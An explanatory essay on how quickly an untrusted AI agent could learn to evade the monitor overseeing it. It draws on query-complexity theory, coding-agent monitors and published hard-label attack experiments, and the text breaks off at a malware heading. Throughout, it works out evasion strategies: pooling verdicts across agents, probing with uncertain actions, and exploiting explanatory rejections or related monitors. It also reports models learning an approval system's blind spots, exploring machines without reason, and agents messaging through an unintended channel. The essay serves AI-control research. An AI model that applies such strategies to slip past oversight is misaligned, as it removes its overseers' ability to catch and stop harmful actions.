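# How quickly could an untrusted AI system learn to evade the monitor overseeing it?

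## What can an AI system learn from a monitor's verdicts?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and send requests over a network, often for hours with nobody watching each step. Developers cannot yet rule out that such a system would act against their wishes, and until they can, it is an *untrusted model*. The term reflects this uncertainty, and many untrusted models may be harmless.

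A common precaution is to place a *monitor* between the model and whatever it could damage. The monitor, which may be a simple program, a second AI model or a person, reviews the untrusted model's actions and accepts or rejects them. Each decision is a *verdict*. Accepted actions go ahead, and rejected ones either stop there or go to a person for a final decision.

Rejecting an action protects the developer, but if the untrusted model can observe the rejection, it also gains a little evidence about which actions the monitor rejects. Acceptances are evidence too. With enough of this evidence, a capable model might work out which forbidden actions would get through. Computer scientists measure how much evidence a task requires in queries. A *query* is one action submitted to a monitor whose verdict the submitter can observe, and a *flagged query* is one that the monitor rejects. The *query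 complexity* of a task is the number of queries it requires, and a theorem may give a lower or upper bound on that number.

### One coding task, step by step

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in one chosen folder and run local commands, all inside a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer and the network. Any action outside the sandbox, often just a routine network call, needs the user's approval. With Auto-review, a separate AI agent decides whether to approve the action instead of the user.

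Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a program whose tests fail.

1. The agent reads the code, edits two files and reruns the tests. All of this happens inside the sandbox, so the monitor has nothing to judge and the agent has no verdict to notice.
2. The repair needs a newer version of a software library, and the download crosses the wall. The monitor approves it. Nobody has to tell the agent so, because the files arrive, and their arrival reveals the verdict.
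3. The agent next tries to delete the old version from a server that other people use. The monitor rejects this, and the agent can tell at once: the command doesn't run, and an error message may add a reason.
4. The agent can now look for a safer route, which may bring another verdict, or stop and ask the user. The user's answer is a verdict as well, and often a wordy one.
5. Meanwhile another monitor may be following the whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that can pause a session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. The agent could notice this verdict only if the pause leaves some trace in what it reads afterwards.
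6. A reviewer may go through the logs after the task is over and object to something. The agent never finds out. A rejection that goes into a record or to a reviewer without the monitored system seeing it is a *silent flag*.

The monitor in step 5 is a *stateful monitor*, which judges each action both on its own and in light of earlier actions. OpenAI built it because the actions in a long series can each look acceptable but add up to something nobody would approve.

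Verdicts also differ in how much information they provide. *Label-only feedback* is a bare accept or reject, without a score, a reason or a severity level. Many real systems provide more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report on agents that surveys what companies do. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. An edit gives the agent more information than a rejection because it contains a version that the reviewer was willing to accept.

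An agent doing normal coding work seems to get a fair number of approvals from its monitor and hardly any denials. Trębacz and colleagues give what they call an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. These ratios shift with the task and the settings.

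### Errors, and why one acceptance proves little

A monitor's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it rejects, and its *miss rate* is the share of forbidden actions it accepts. Even if all seven denials in the Codex snapshot were mistakes, the false positive rate on reviewed actions would be only about 1%. We can't estimate the miss rate from the snapshot, because counting misses requires knowing which actions the monitor should have stopped.

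To find what a monitor misses, developers need cases where they already know whether the model misbehaved. OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which a model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every remaining miss to be of low severity. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason. In another, it started a command with fewer restrictions than the job needed. This evidence is useful but thin, because OpenAI gave no percentage and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour.

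A developer can usually reduce a monitor's false positives by accepting more misses, or the reverse. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. But false positives can also cause misses when people give the final approval. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic and Perplexity identify "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, in which users who face repeated prompts begin to approve without looking.

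Suppose a monitor misses 5% of forbidden actions, and an untrusted model gets one past it. If that action is destructive enough, it may do all the harm that matters, but the model has not yet learned how to evade the monitor. If it made twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, it would get at least one through by luck about 64% of the time, and repeating the successful attempt would most likely fail.

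*Reliable evasion* requires more than a single success. The model must find a kind of forbidden action that the monitor accepts at a stated high rate on fresh cases. If the stated rate is 95%, one acceptance is very weak evidence. An observer would need to see 59 acceptances in a row, on independent fresh cases, to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least that high. A model might gamble on much less evidence. Still, the gap between one success and reliable evasion is large, so a count of "queries to evade a monitor" means little unless the reader knows which of the two was measured.

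### Where the learning could happen

The most immediate learning happens within a single task. Everything the agent has read and done stays in its working context, so a rejection at step 3 can shape what it tries at step 4. No part of the model changes, and the lesson is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. Developers usually want this kind of learning. When Codex found a safer path after a denial, it was using the verdict as intended. But OpenAI also found that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. The same ability produces both results, so it is hard to prevent the second without losing the first.

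An agent can also carry lessons from one task to another through notes it keeps for later sessions, or share them with other agents through messages. Clearing an agent's memory after each session is the obvious countermeasure, but it helps only if no other channel stays open. Tencent Cloud's system for running agents gives each session its own virtual machine and clears the memory at the end. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's safeguards, agents the company had meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a shared internal service in July 2026.

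If agents can share the verdicts they see, the number that a single agent receives badly understates how many it could learn from. According to the same account, OpenAI set a team of 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem. If each agent in a team of that size took 100 actions, at the ratios in the Codex snapshot, a typical agent would see seven verdicts and probably no rejections, while the whole team would receive 72,000 verdicts, including 700 rejections.

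Training alters the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a developer rewards a model for actions that the monitor accepts, or selects training examples by the monitor's verdicts, the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever the monitor lets pass. This can happen even if the model doesn't remember any particular verdict and isn't trying to evade anything, and clearing its memory afterwards doesn't undo the shift.

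A model might also evade a monitor without any feedback, either by luck or because it already knows a good deal about how monitors of that type behave. The *blind success rate* is the chance that an evasion works before the model has observed any verdict. It can differ greatly from the miss rate, which is an average over a set of forbidden actions that testers put together, because it concerns the actions that this particular model would choose. A capable model may choose better than the testers did. It may also have an advantage if the monitor is closely related to it, and monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models.

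Testing attempts on a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the real detector, falls between working blind and getting feedback from the detector itself. The tests give real feedback, but the defender doesn't see them or have any record of them, so an attempt the defender thinks was made blind may have followed a lot of practice.

### How developers use monitoring in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what a company can monitor in an AI system: the hardware, the user's behaviour, the inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The report describes such safeguards as widely used and often effective against unintentional harm, but imperfect against attacks designed to defeat them. It also cautions against relying on people to approve each step, since many decisions come too fast and reviewers tend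 to trust the machine too much.

Casper and Mindermann, writing in July 2026 for a group of more than 100 contributors, say monitoring and intervention are "nearly ubiquitous" among the most advanced systems, but vary in rigour. Their report and its companion report on agents both warn that a monitor becomes less reliable when developers train a system on the monitor's outputs. The companion report recommends graduated responses rather than only allowing an action or killing the process. In one scheme it cites, the system stops, refers the matter to a person, or retries with a revised plan.

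The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and expressly excludes agents that work as engineered while pursuing the wrong goals. Its advice to "retry with a revised plan" is sensible for a confused agent, but each retry gives an untrusted model another query it can use to study the monitor.

OpenAI has published the most detail about its own practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company now monitors its most advanced models in almost every setting inside and outside the firm, and in every internal use that involves tools. Employees who use Codex are expected to run it with Auto-review, so the coding task above resembles ordinary work there.

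The word "monitor" may refer to several layers of oversight. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

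Most public evidence on how well these systems work comes from the companies that run them. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that outside evaluators get employee-like access to developers' internal systems and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It included the monitoring of internal agents among the first things they should examine.

### Four quantities

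How quickly an untrusted model could learn to evade its monitor depends first on the blind success rate, the share of attempts that would get past the monitor before the model has seen any verdicts. Learning matters most when blind attempts usually fail. If half of them would work anyway, the model has little need to learn, and leaked verdicts are not the defender's main problem.

Next comes the information in each verdict, which has an exact measure. If a monitor rejects a share *p* of actions, and the model knows nothing more about which ones, a label-only verdict carries on average

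H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This can never exceed one bit, and it reaches one bit only when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. With 7 rejections in 720 it comes to about 0.08 bits, or some 57 bits for all 720 verdicts together. Ordinary work is a slow way to learn about a monitor, because nearly every answer is the expected one. Reasons, scores and edits can push the figure well above one bit.

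The more verdicts an AI system sees, the more it can learn about the monitor. The number of verdicts depends on how often the system's actions reach the monitor, how many agents pool their experience, and whether they retain any information after a session ends.

How much a model can learn also depends on the consequences of a rejection. In the Codex snapshot, the agent had to take a detour or ask the user a question after a denial. At the other extreme, OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model altogether after seeing what it had done. By the formula, a model gets a full bit from every label-only verdict only if the monitor rejects half the actions it submits. That is no obstacle if rejections have no consequences, but if a handful of them leads to an investigation or a shutdown, the model may be stopped long before it has learned all it could from the verdicts.

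## How many queries does theory say are needed?

The average of 0.08 bits per verdict in the Codex snapshot covers two very unequal answers. Information theory measures an answer by how surprising it is: an answer that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries exactly one. A rejection that had a 1% chance carries 6.64 bits, as much as six or seven coin tosses. An acceptance that had a 99% chance carries 0.0145 bits, which is next to nothing. *Entropy*, the quantity that the formula for H(p) gives, is the average of the two, with each weighted by how often it comes:

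0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

Rejections are rare, yet they supply about four-fifths of the total.

The probabilities here are the ones the observer assigns to each verdict. The 1% rejection rate describes ordinary work, and an untrusted model might learn much faster by choosing actions whose verdicts it couldn't predict. It would also need information relevant to evasion. A model could learn a great deal about which network calls get approved and still not know how to get a forbidden action accepted.

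### The floor from blind luck

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved a lower bound on the number of queries that depends on how well an attacker could do without any verdicts. Their attacker faces a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into two classes, and may shift each input by a small distance to make the classifier get it wrong. The attacker knows the task and the training method, and has unlimited computing power. It doesn't know the training examples or the random choices made in training, so it can't simply rebuild the classifier. It succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as it could if it had the classifier's full description.

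The number of queries *q* that such an attacker needs is at least

q ≥ log₂((1 − k) / b)

where *k* is the probability of failure that the attacker tolerates, and *b* is the best blind success rate: the highest chance that any single plan, fixed before the first query, would succeed.

Głuch and Urbanke prove this through entropy, but a simple count gives the same answer. A label-only verdict has two possible values, so *q* verdicts have at most 2^q possible outcomes, and the attacker can prepare one plan for each. Each plan has at most a *b* chance of being right, so together they succeed at most 2^q × b of the time, and each verdict can at most double the attacker's chance of success. To evade the monitor, the attacker needs 2^q × b to reach at least 1 − k.

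With *k* at 1%, the floor looks like this:

| Best blind success rate | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 |

These numbers are small and grow slowly. If a developer makes a monitor a thousand times harder to evade without any queries, the minimum number of queries rises by only about ten.

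But this is only a lower bound. To succeed with 20 queries, an attacker would need 20 questions that each halve its remaining possibilities, and a good plan for each of the roughly one million possible sequences of answers. Nobody has shown that such questions exist for a real monitor, and a real search could take thousands of queries. The bound is useful mainly for ruling out attacks that use very few queries. If the blind success rate is one in a million, no attacker, however capable, can learn to evade the monitor reliably from five label-only verdicts, but if the rate is one in ten, the bound rules out almost nothing.

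The minimum number of queries rises when one verdict is much more likely than the other. The figure of 20 assumes that each query yields a full bit. If the attacker instead tried only actions with a 1% chance of rejection, each verdict would yield 0.08 bits on average, and it would need close to 250 queries to gather the same information.

The value of *b* also has to match the standard of success. If the aim is reliable evasion, *b* is the chance of guessing, without feedback from the monitor, a kind of forbidden action that the monitor consistently misses. This may be far lower than the chance that a single attempt goes undetected. For example, if a monitor misses 5% of forbidden actions more or less at random, *b* could be nearly zero, because there would be no kind of action it consistently misses. If it misses 5% because it never catches one particular kind of action, *b* could be high,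 provided the model can guess which kind.

### Why some detectors force more queries

The blind success rate is tiny when a detector's mistakes could lie in a great many places. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as high entropy in the *decision boundary*, the line or surface that separates the inputs a classifier accepts from those it rejects. They analyze two kinds of classifier.

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke consider one whose training examples are scattered along two parallel line segments, one for each class. They prove that the number of queries an attacker needs to come close to the largest achievable error grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Because each label depends only on the closest training example, querying one end of the segments gives the attacker almost no information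 about where the boundary runs at the other end, so the attacker has to explore all of it. The proof covers only this two-dimensional task, though Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that something similar holds in higher dimensions.

If the defender separates the same two segments with a straight line, the protection disappears. Two points determine a line, so the number of queries needed no longer depends on the number of training examples.

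The other case is a small neural network whose units square their inputs. It has to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. In an earlier experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite, such a network was trained on a million examples in 500 dimensions. Its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but shifts of only 0.18 were enough to make it fail on about half of the inputs. An attacker who knows the network exactly can easily make it fail.

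An attacker who has to learn by querying faces a harder task. Głuch and Urbanke argue that it takes at least on the order of *d* queries, where *d* is the number of dimensions. ("On the order of" leaves out a constant factor, which may be large or small.) They prove this for a simplified version of the network's errors and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They also expect about *d*² queries to be enough, because the network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about *d*² numbers to describe. If both estimates hold, an attacker in 500 dimensions would need between 500 and 250,000 queries, leaving aside the unknown constants.

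Accuracy helps as well, but not much. For a detector with an ordinary error rate δ, Głuch and Urbanke derive a floor of

log₂(η / (3Cδ))

queries. Here η is the share of inputs on which a fully informed attacker could cause an error, and *C* measures how unevenly the detector's mistakes are spread. Suppose η is one half and *C* is 10. An error rate of one in a thousand then gives a floor of 5 queries, and an error rate of one in a million gives 15. That is the same poor exchange as before, with a thousandfold improvement buying ten queries. The value of *C* deserves attention too. If a monitor's mistakes cluster on one recognisable kind of action, *C* is large and the floor can vanish altogether, however good the monitor's average looks.

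A defender can also add entropy deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe a randomised wrapper that fits around any accurate classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error rate. It guarantees that an attacker needs at least on the order of s/(t√d) queries, where *s* is the distance between the two classes, *t* is the largest shift the attacker may make, and *d* is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and shifts a thousandth of the distance between the classes, that is about 10 queries, ignoring the constant factor. The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions or the size of the allowed shift grows, so it seems to be little help when the monitored AI can rewrite an action from scratch.

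A complicated detector may still be easy to evade. Głuch and Urbanke think the number of queries needed to defeat a classifier is strongly connected to the number of ways the classifier can vary. But VC dimension, the usual measure of a classifier's flexibility, doesn't capture this connection. For some tasks, the number of queries needed is far smaller than the VC dimension.

### The cost of the cheapest evasion

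Older work, which began with spam filters, gives upper as well as lower bounds on the number of queries needed. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalized the problem. The filter represents each message as a list of features, such as which words it contains. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and has a preferred message in mind. Every change to the preferred message makes it less useful to the attacker. For example, if a spammer gets a message through by deleting the product's name, the message won't sell the product.

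The attacker in this set-up can get some message past the filter from the start. It wants an accepted message whose cost is close to the lowest possible. An untrusted model likewise already knows plenty of harmless actions that pass. Its equivalent of cost would be how much of its aim it has to give up before the monitor accepts the action.

Lowd and Meek's main result concerns linear classifiers, which add up a message's weighted features and block the message if the total is over a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. If the features vary continuously, an attacker can find a change that evades the classifier and is within any chosen margin of the smallest such change. This takes polynomially many queries, which means the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

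The problem is harder when features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present. Deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is then NP-complete, and no fast general method is known for such problems. But the attacker doesn't need to decide this. If every change counts equally, polynomially many queries are enough to find a way past the classifier that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek also tried this search on simulated filters trained on real e-mail, where the median search took between about 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words.

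Evading more general rules can be anywhere from trivial to hopeless. If a filter blocks exactly the messages that have one particular combination of features, the attacker needs only one query per feature to work out the combination. At the other extreme, Lowd and Meek imagine a filter that accepts only two messages. The attacker knows one and wants to find the other. Every wrong guess brings the same rejection and eliminates only one candidate, so with 30 yes-or-no features, the attacker has to guess among about a billion candidates. The attacker can predict nearly every answer, so the answers have low entropy and provide little information. A strict allowlist, which permits a few specified actions and refuses everything else, is hard to evade for the same reason.

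*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the results from straight boundaries to curved ones, provided that either the blocked region or the accepted region is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Many anomaly detectors meet this condition, such as one that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour, whose accepted region is a ball.

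Take the case in which the blocked region is convex and the cost of an evasion is the sum of the changes to its features, each with its own weight. Two quantities then determine the number of queries besides the number of features, *D*:

- *L* is the number of steps that a one-dimensional search needs to pin down the lowest cost to the precision the attacker wants. If the attacker knows the lowest cost to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to be within 10% of it, *L* is 7. Starting from a factor of a million would raise it only to 8.
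- *W* is the number of directions in which the attacker may have to look. Each feature can go up or down, so *W* is 2*D*.

Nelson and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can do with fewer than *D* queries, or *L* if that is larger. With fewer queries than features, some direction always remains unexplored, and a cheaper evasion could lie there without contradicting any answer so far. They also give a method that never needs more than

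L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × W

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 features, *L* is 7, *W* is 200 and ⌈√7⌉ is 3, so the ceiling is 7 + 7 × 200 = 1,407. Their simpler method has a ceiling of L × W, which happens to be slightly lower here, at 1,400. The refined version pays off at higher precision: if *L* were 100, it would need at most 4,300 queries and the simple one up to 20,000.

For a detector of this type with 100 known features, the theoretical worst case is between 100 and about 1,400 queries. An attacker would need more queries if the accepted region were the convex one. For that case, Nelson and colleagues give an upper bound that grows with the fifth power of the number of features, which for 100 features is ten billion queries before constants and logarithmic factors. Because this is only an upper bound, the attacker may not need that many.

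Perhaps the paper's most important finding for a defender is that an attacker can evade the detector without reconstructing it. Mapping the whole boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries, but the methods behind these upper bounds leave most of the boundary unknown. A developer therefore can't show that a monitor is safe from evasion just by showing that nobody could copy it from its verdicts.

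### When straight-line distance makes the search hopeless

The figure of 1,407 depends on how the attacker measures changes to its preferred input. If it adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature, the inputs within a given total change form a many-sided diamond with 2*D* corners (200 here). Because the blocked region is convex, a detector that rejects all 200 corners must also block everything inside the diamond, so no evasion exists with a smaller total change.

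Under Euclidean cost, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the same set of points is a ball. A ball has no corners to check. Rejected points on its surface prove something only about the solid shape they span, and in high dimensions a modest number of points spans a shape that falls well short of filling the ball. Cheaper evasions could lie in the gaps. Nelson and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost needs, in the worst case, at least

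α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

With 100 features, getting within 10% of the lowest cost takes at least 2 × 10³⁷ queries, more than any attacker will ever make. Getting within a factor of two takes at least 1.3 million. If the attacker will accept ten times the lowest cost, the bound falls to 2 queries, and above that multiple the corner-based search works again.

The exponential number of queries is for finding an evasion that requires close to the smallest possible change. An untrusted model would need only an action that passes the monitor and still achieves most of its purpose, not proof that its changes were near the minimum. Whether ten times the minimum is too much depends on how small the minimum is. If a monitor is so weak that trivial changes get a forbidden action through, changes ten times as large may be trivial too. The intractability result therefore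 protects a defender only when the smallest change that evades the monitor is already almost too large for the attacker's purpose.

### What comparisons add

Some monitors return a risk score or severity level as well as a verdict. The AI system can then tell which of two rejected actions came closer to acceptance, which it can't do with label-only feedback. Optimisation theory gives bounds on how many queries are needed when such comparisons are available.

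*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies the search for the lowest point of an unknown function of *n* variables when one can only choose two points and learn which is lower. Part of the motivation was that people being fitted for glasses or a hearing aid can say "better" or "worse" but can't give a score. The function has to be strongly convex, roughly a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount.

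Jamieson and colleagues prove that if each comparison is right with a fixed probability above one half, the error can't shrink faster than exponentially in *T*/*n*, where *T* is the number of comparisons. At that limit, each halving of the error takes a number of comparisons proportional to *n*. Their method comes fairly close, with an error that shrinks exponentially in √(*T*/*n*). If comparisons get less reliable as the two points get closer, as happens with noisy scores, the limit is far stricter, and halving the error typically requires quadrupling *T*.

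They also found that, as *T* grows, comparisons are about as good as noisy scores. Hiding a monitor's risk scores would therefore help less than its designer might hope if the AI could still learn which of two actions scored lower.

Newer work supports this for a wider class of functions. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, assume noise-free answers but don't require the bowl to curve everywhere. They show that an optimizer needs no more comparisons than exact function values, up to logarithmic factors. With *d* variables and an error that has to shrink by a factor of roughly *A*, the number of comparisons needed is of order d√A. This holds for *A* between 32 and d², where no method can do substantially better.

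Their result also shows that ceilings can fall. With 1,000 variables and an *A* of 10,000, the best earlier method for this class needed on the order of a million comparisons, and the new one needs on the order of 100,000, both before logarithmic factors. An automated research system called Long Tails produced a method with nearly the same bound at about the same time. A ceiling reflects only the best method found so far, so a later paper could lower one that a defender relies on. New methods can't lower a floor, because it is proved for every possible method.

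The number of variables may matter less than it seems to. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) analyses functions that have many variables but respond to only a few combinations of them. It shows that the number of queries can scale with the number of combinations instead of the number of variables, even if the searcher never finds out which combinations matter. If a function of 10,000 variables depends on only 20 combinations, the relevant number is 20. The result also covers functions that aren't bowl-shaped, but for these it guarantees only that the search reaches a place where the function is nearly flat, which may not be the lowest point.

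### A monitor that reads text and code

None of these results was about an AI model reviewing a coding agent, and the ceilings carry over much less well than the floors.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the detector applies one fixed rule and always gives the same answer to the same query. A language model used as a monitor may judge the same action differently on two occasions, and a search method that discards a whole direction after a single rejection can fail badly if that rejection was a fluke. Developers also replace and retune monitors, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats today's filter would help against a retrained one. If the monitor is stateful, its verdict on an action also changes with what came before.

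The counting argument behind the Głuch and Urbanke floor needs no such assumption. It uses only the fact that each verdict has two possible values, so it still holds if the monitor is noisy or changes between queries, as long as *b* refers to the monitor that the final plan will face. It also doesn't depend on geometry, so it applies to programs and prose as well as to points in space.

The geometric results need a list of features, and they assume that the attacker knows the list and can submit any combination of values. For text and code, there is no agreed list. By analogy with the result of El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues, how many queries are needed probably depends on the number of distinct things the monitor responds to, which nobody has published for a monitor in use. Counting every character of a program as a feature would make *D* enormous, but the resulting minimum of *D* queries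 would probably be too high, because most characters don't affect the verdict.

Lowd and Meek's spam experiment suggests that incomplete knowledge of the features hinders an attacker but usually doesn't stop it. Their filters used almost 290,000 features, while the simulated attacker had lists of only 1,000 to 23,000 English words. In 16% of runs against one type of filter and 28% against the other, the attacker couldn't begin because it never found a feature that changed the verdict. In more than half of the remaining runs, it evaded the filter with changes to its message that were at most 17% larger than the smallest that would have worked.

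An attacker must also turn a point in feature space back into a real object. Nelson and colleagues list this among the obstacles a real attacker would face, because a query has to be an actual e-mail and finding one with exactly the desired features is hard in general. It is probably less hard for a language model, which can write a program to a description. But there is usually no program halfway between two others for it to write. Convexity has no clear meaning for programs, and changing one character can stop a program from running or reverse what it does. This makes the ceiling of 1,407 queries less reliable as a forecast, since a search over programs might take far more, or far fewer if the monitor has an obvious gap.

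The Głuch and Urbanke floor depends on the attacker's prior knowledge through *b*, the blind success rate. They assume the attacker knows how the defender trained the classifier but not on which examples. An untrusted model might know its monitor better than that, particularly if the two are closely related. Better prior knowledge raises *b*, and each doubling of *b* lowers the floor by one query. The floor is already low, so if *b* starts at one in a thousand, ten doublings remove it entirely.

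The minimum of 20 queries for a one-in-a-million blind success rate holds only if the monitor returns nothing but a verdict. A one-sentence explanation of why the monitor objected can carry well over 20 bits, and if those bits help the agent evade the monitor, the theorem no longer excludes success after a single rejection. That doesn't mean a single explanation would be enough. But anyone who uses the minimum in a safety argument has to make sure that the agent sees only the verdict, and error messages from ordinary software usually contain more than that.

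Finally, all these theorems count queries but attach no penalty to them, even to those the detector rejects. Nelson and colleagues note that their searches make an attacker's intentions easier to infer, but they leave this out of their analysis because they wanted to study the worst case.

If 720 of every 10,000 actions are reviewed, as with Codex, a single agent would have to take about 19,500 actions to submit 1,407 queries. A team of 10,000 agents that pooled their verdicts would need about two actions each. However, the search would look different from ordinary work. The method with the 1,407-query ceiling can take 200 rejections in a row to show that no evasion exists below a given cost, whereas the Codex monitor issued 7 rejections in 720 reviews.

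## How many queries have published experiments needed?

The theorems describe idealised detectors and the best or worst possible search, while experiments measure how many queries a particular method used on a particular detector. Most published counts come from classifiers of images, text and malware, which researchers have tested with label-only feedback for years. The counts range from an average of fewer than four queries to more than 100,000. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

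### Image classifiers

In the usual experiment on an image classifier, researchers take a picture that the classifier labels correctly and look for an altered copy that it labels differently. They limit how much the copy may differ from the original, because otherwise they could succeed by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a car.

The first method to work from labels alone, published in 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). The paper compares that method with four later ones on ResNet-50, a standard research classifier, using photographs from the ImageNet collection. The median number of queries, at which about half the pictures had an altered copy within the limit on the size of the change, ranged from 328 to 9,731 across the methods. At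 least half of the queries were flagged, but these totals count flagged queries the same as any others.

The comparison includes the 2017 method, which needed a median of 4,555 queries. Better settings may explain some of the drop from 100,000, but most of it probably comes from an easier test, in which a moderate change was enough and the attack had to succeed on only half the pictures. The number of queries also depends on how the change is measured. One of the later methods needed a median of 1,752 when the limit applied to the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and 3,591 when it applied to the largest change in any one pixel.

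By January 2026, the median for ResNet-50 had come down to 39. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested 200 pictures and reported how many succeeded within each budget:

| Query budget | Share of pictures that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 20 | 39.5% |
| 50 | 55% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% |

The newer study used a looser limit than the strictest one in the 2023 comparison, letting a pixel change by 5% of the brightness range instead of about 3%. The fastest method from 2023 is in both studies, so we can roughly estimate how much this mattered. It needed a median of 328 queries under the old limit and 263 under the new one. Most of the fall to 39 therefore seems to come from better methods, and only a small part from the looser limit.

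The average in the same experiment was 180 queries, more than four times the median, because a few pictures needed far more queries than the rest. The average therefore overstates how hard a typical picture was. Attacks on a larger, more recent classifier had an even longer tail. Half succeeded within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, but the limit had to be 40,000 for all of them to succeed. A defender who looked only at the median would miss how many queries the hardest pictures need.

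Classifiers trained on altered pictures as a defense were much harder to fool. With 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues fooled them on 21% to 50.5% of pictures, depending on the classifier and the version of their method, compared with 97.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Published attacks on commercial systems have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues attacked four image-labelling services, from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, and fooled them on 75% to 100% of pictures. Successful attempts took 19 or 20 queries on average. But Debenedetti and colleagues found a commercial detector of sexual images much harder to fool than the research models. They reported results for it with a limit on image changes four times as loose as the one they used for ResNet-50, and the changes were visible to the eye. They suspect the detector was harder to fool because it accepted only ordinary image files, which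 rule out very fine adjustments.

Another cause may be the number of possible answers. A labelling service chooses among many labels, and an attack succeeds even if it only changes the label from one breed of dog to another. An attack on a detector of sexual images has to move its answer all the way from "likely" to "unlikely". A monitor has two verdicts, and only one of them helps an untrusted model, so the detector is probably the better comparison.

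### Text classifiers

Text is closer to what a monitor reads. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (*LBA*, 2026) gave language models tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive or negative, then looked for an altered review that got a different answer. They saw only the model's answer and set limits of 50 to 1,000 queries, with higher limits for longer texts.

Attacks succeeded against BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 90.7% of short film reviews within 50 queries and on 97.1% of long business reviews within 200. They succeeded less often against the much larger GPT-4o, at 71.7% and 50.7% with the same query limits. Two other chat models were about as vulnerable as BERT on the short reviews, but attacks on them succeeded for only 63% and 75% of the long ones. Attacks seem to be harder when the text is longer and the model is more capable, even with four times as many queries.

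These percentages count every changed label, including any that changed because the alteration changed the text's meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered short reviews that had fooled BERT, this time with a budget of 100 queries. The volunteers gave the original label only 70.4% of the time. If the meaning really had changed in the other cases, BERT's failure rate at that budget would fall from 94% to about 66%. This correction is probably too large, because people also disagree about some unaltered reviews. The volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time for long film reviews, so the problem mainly affects short texts, where a single word can express the whole opinion.

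### Android malware: twenty queries after 25,000 practice runs

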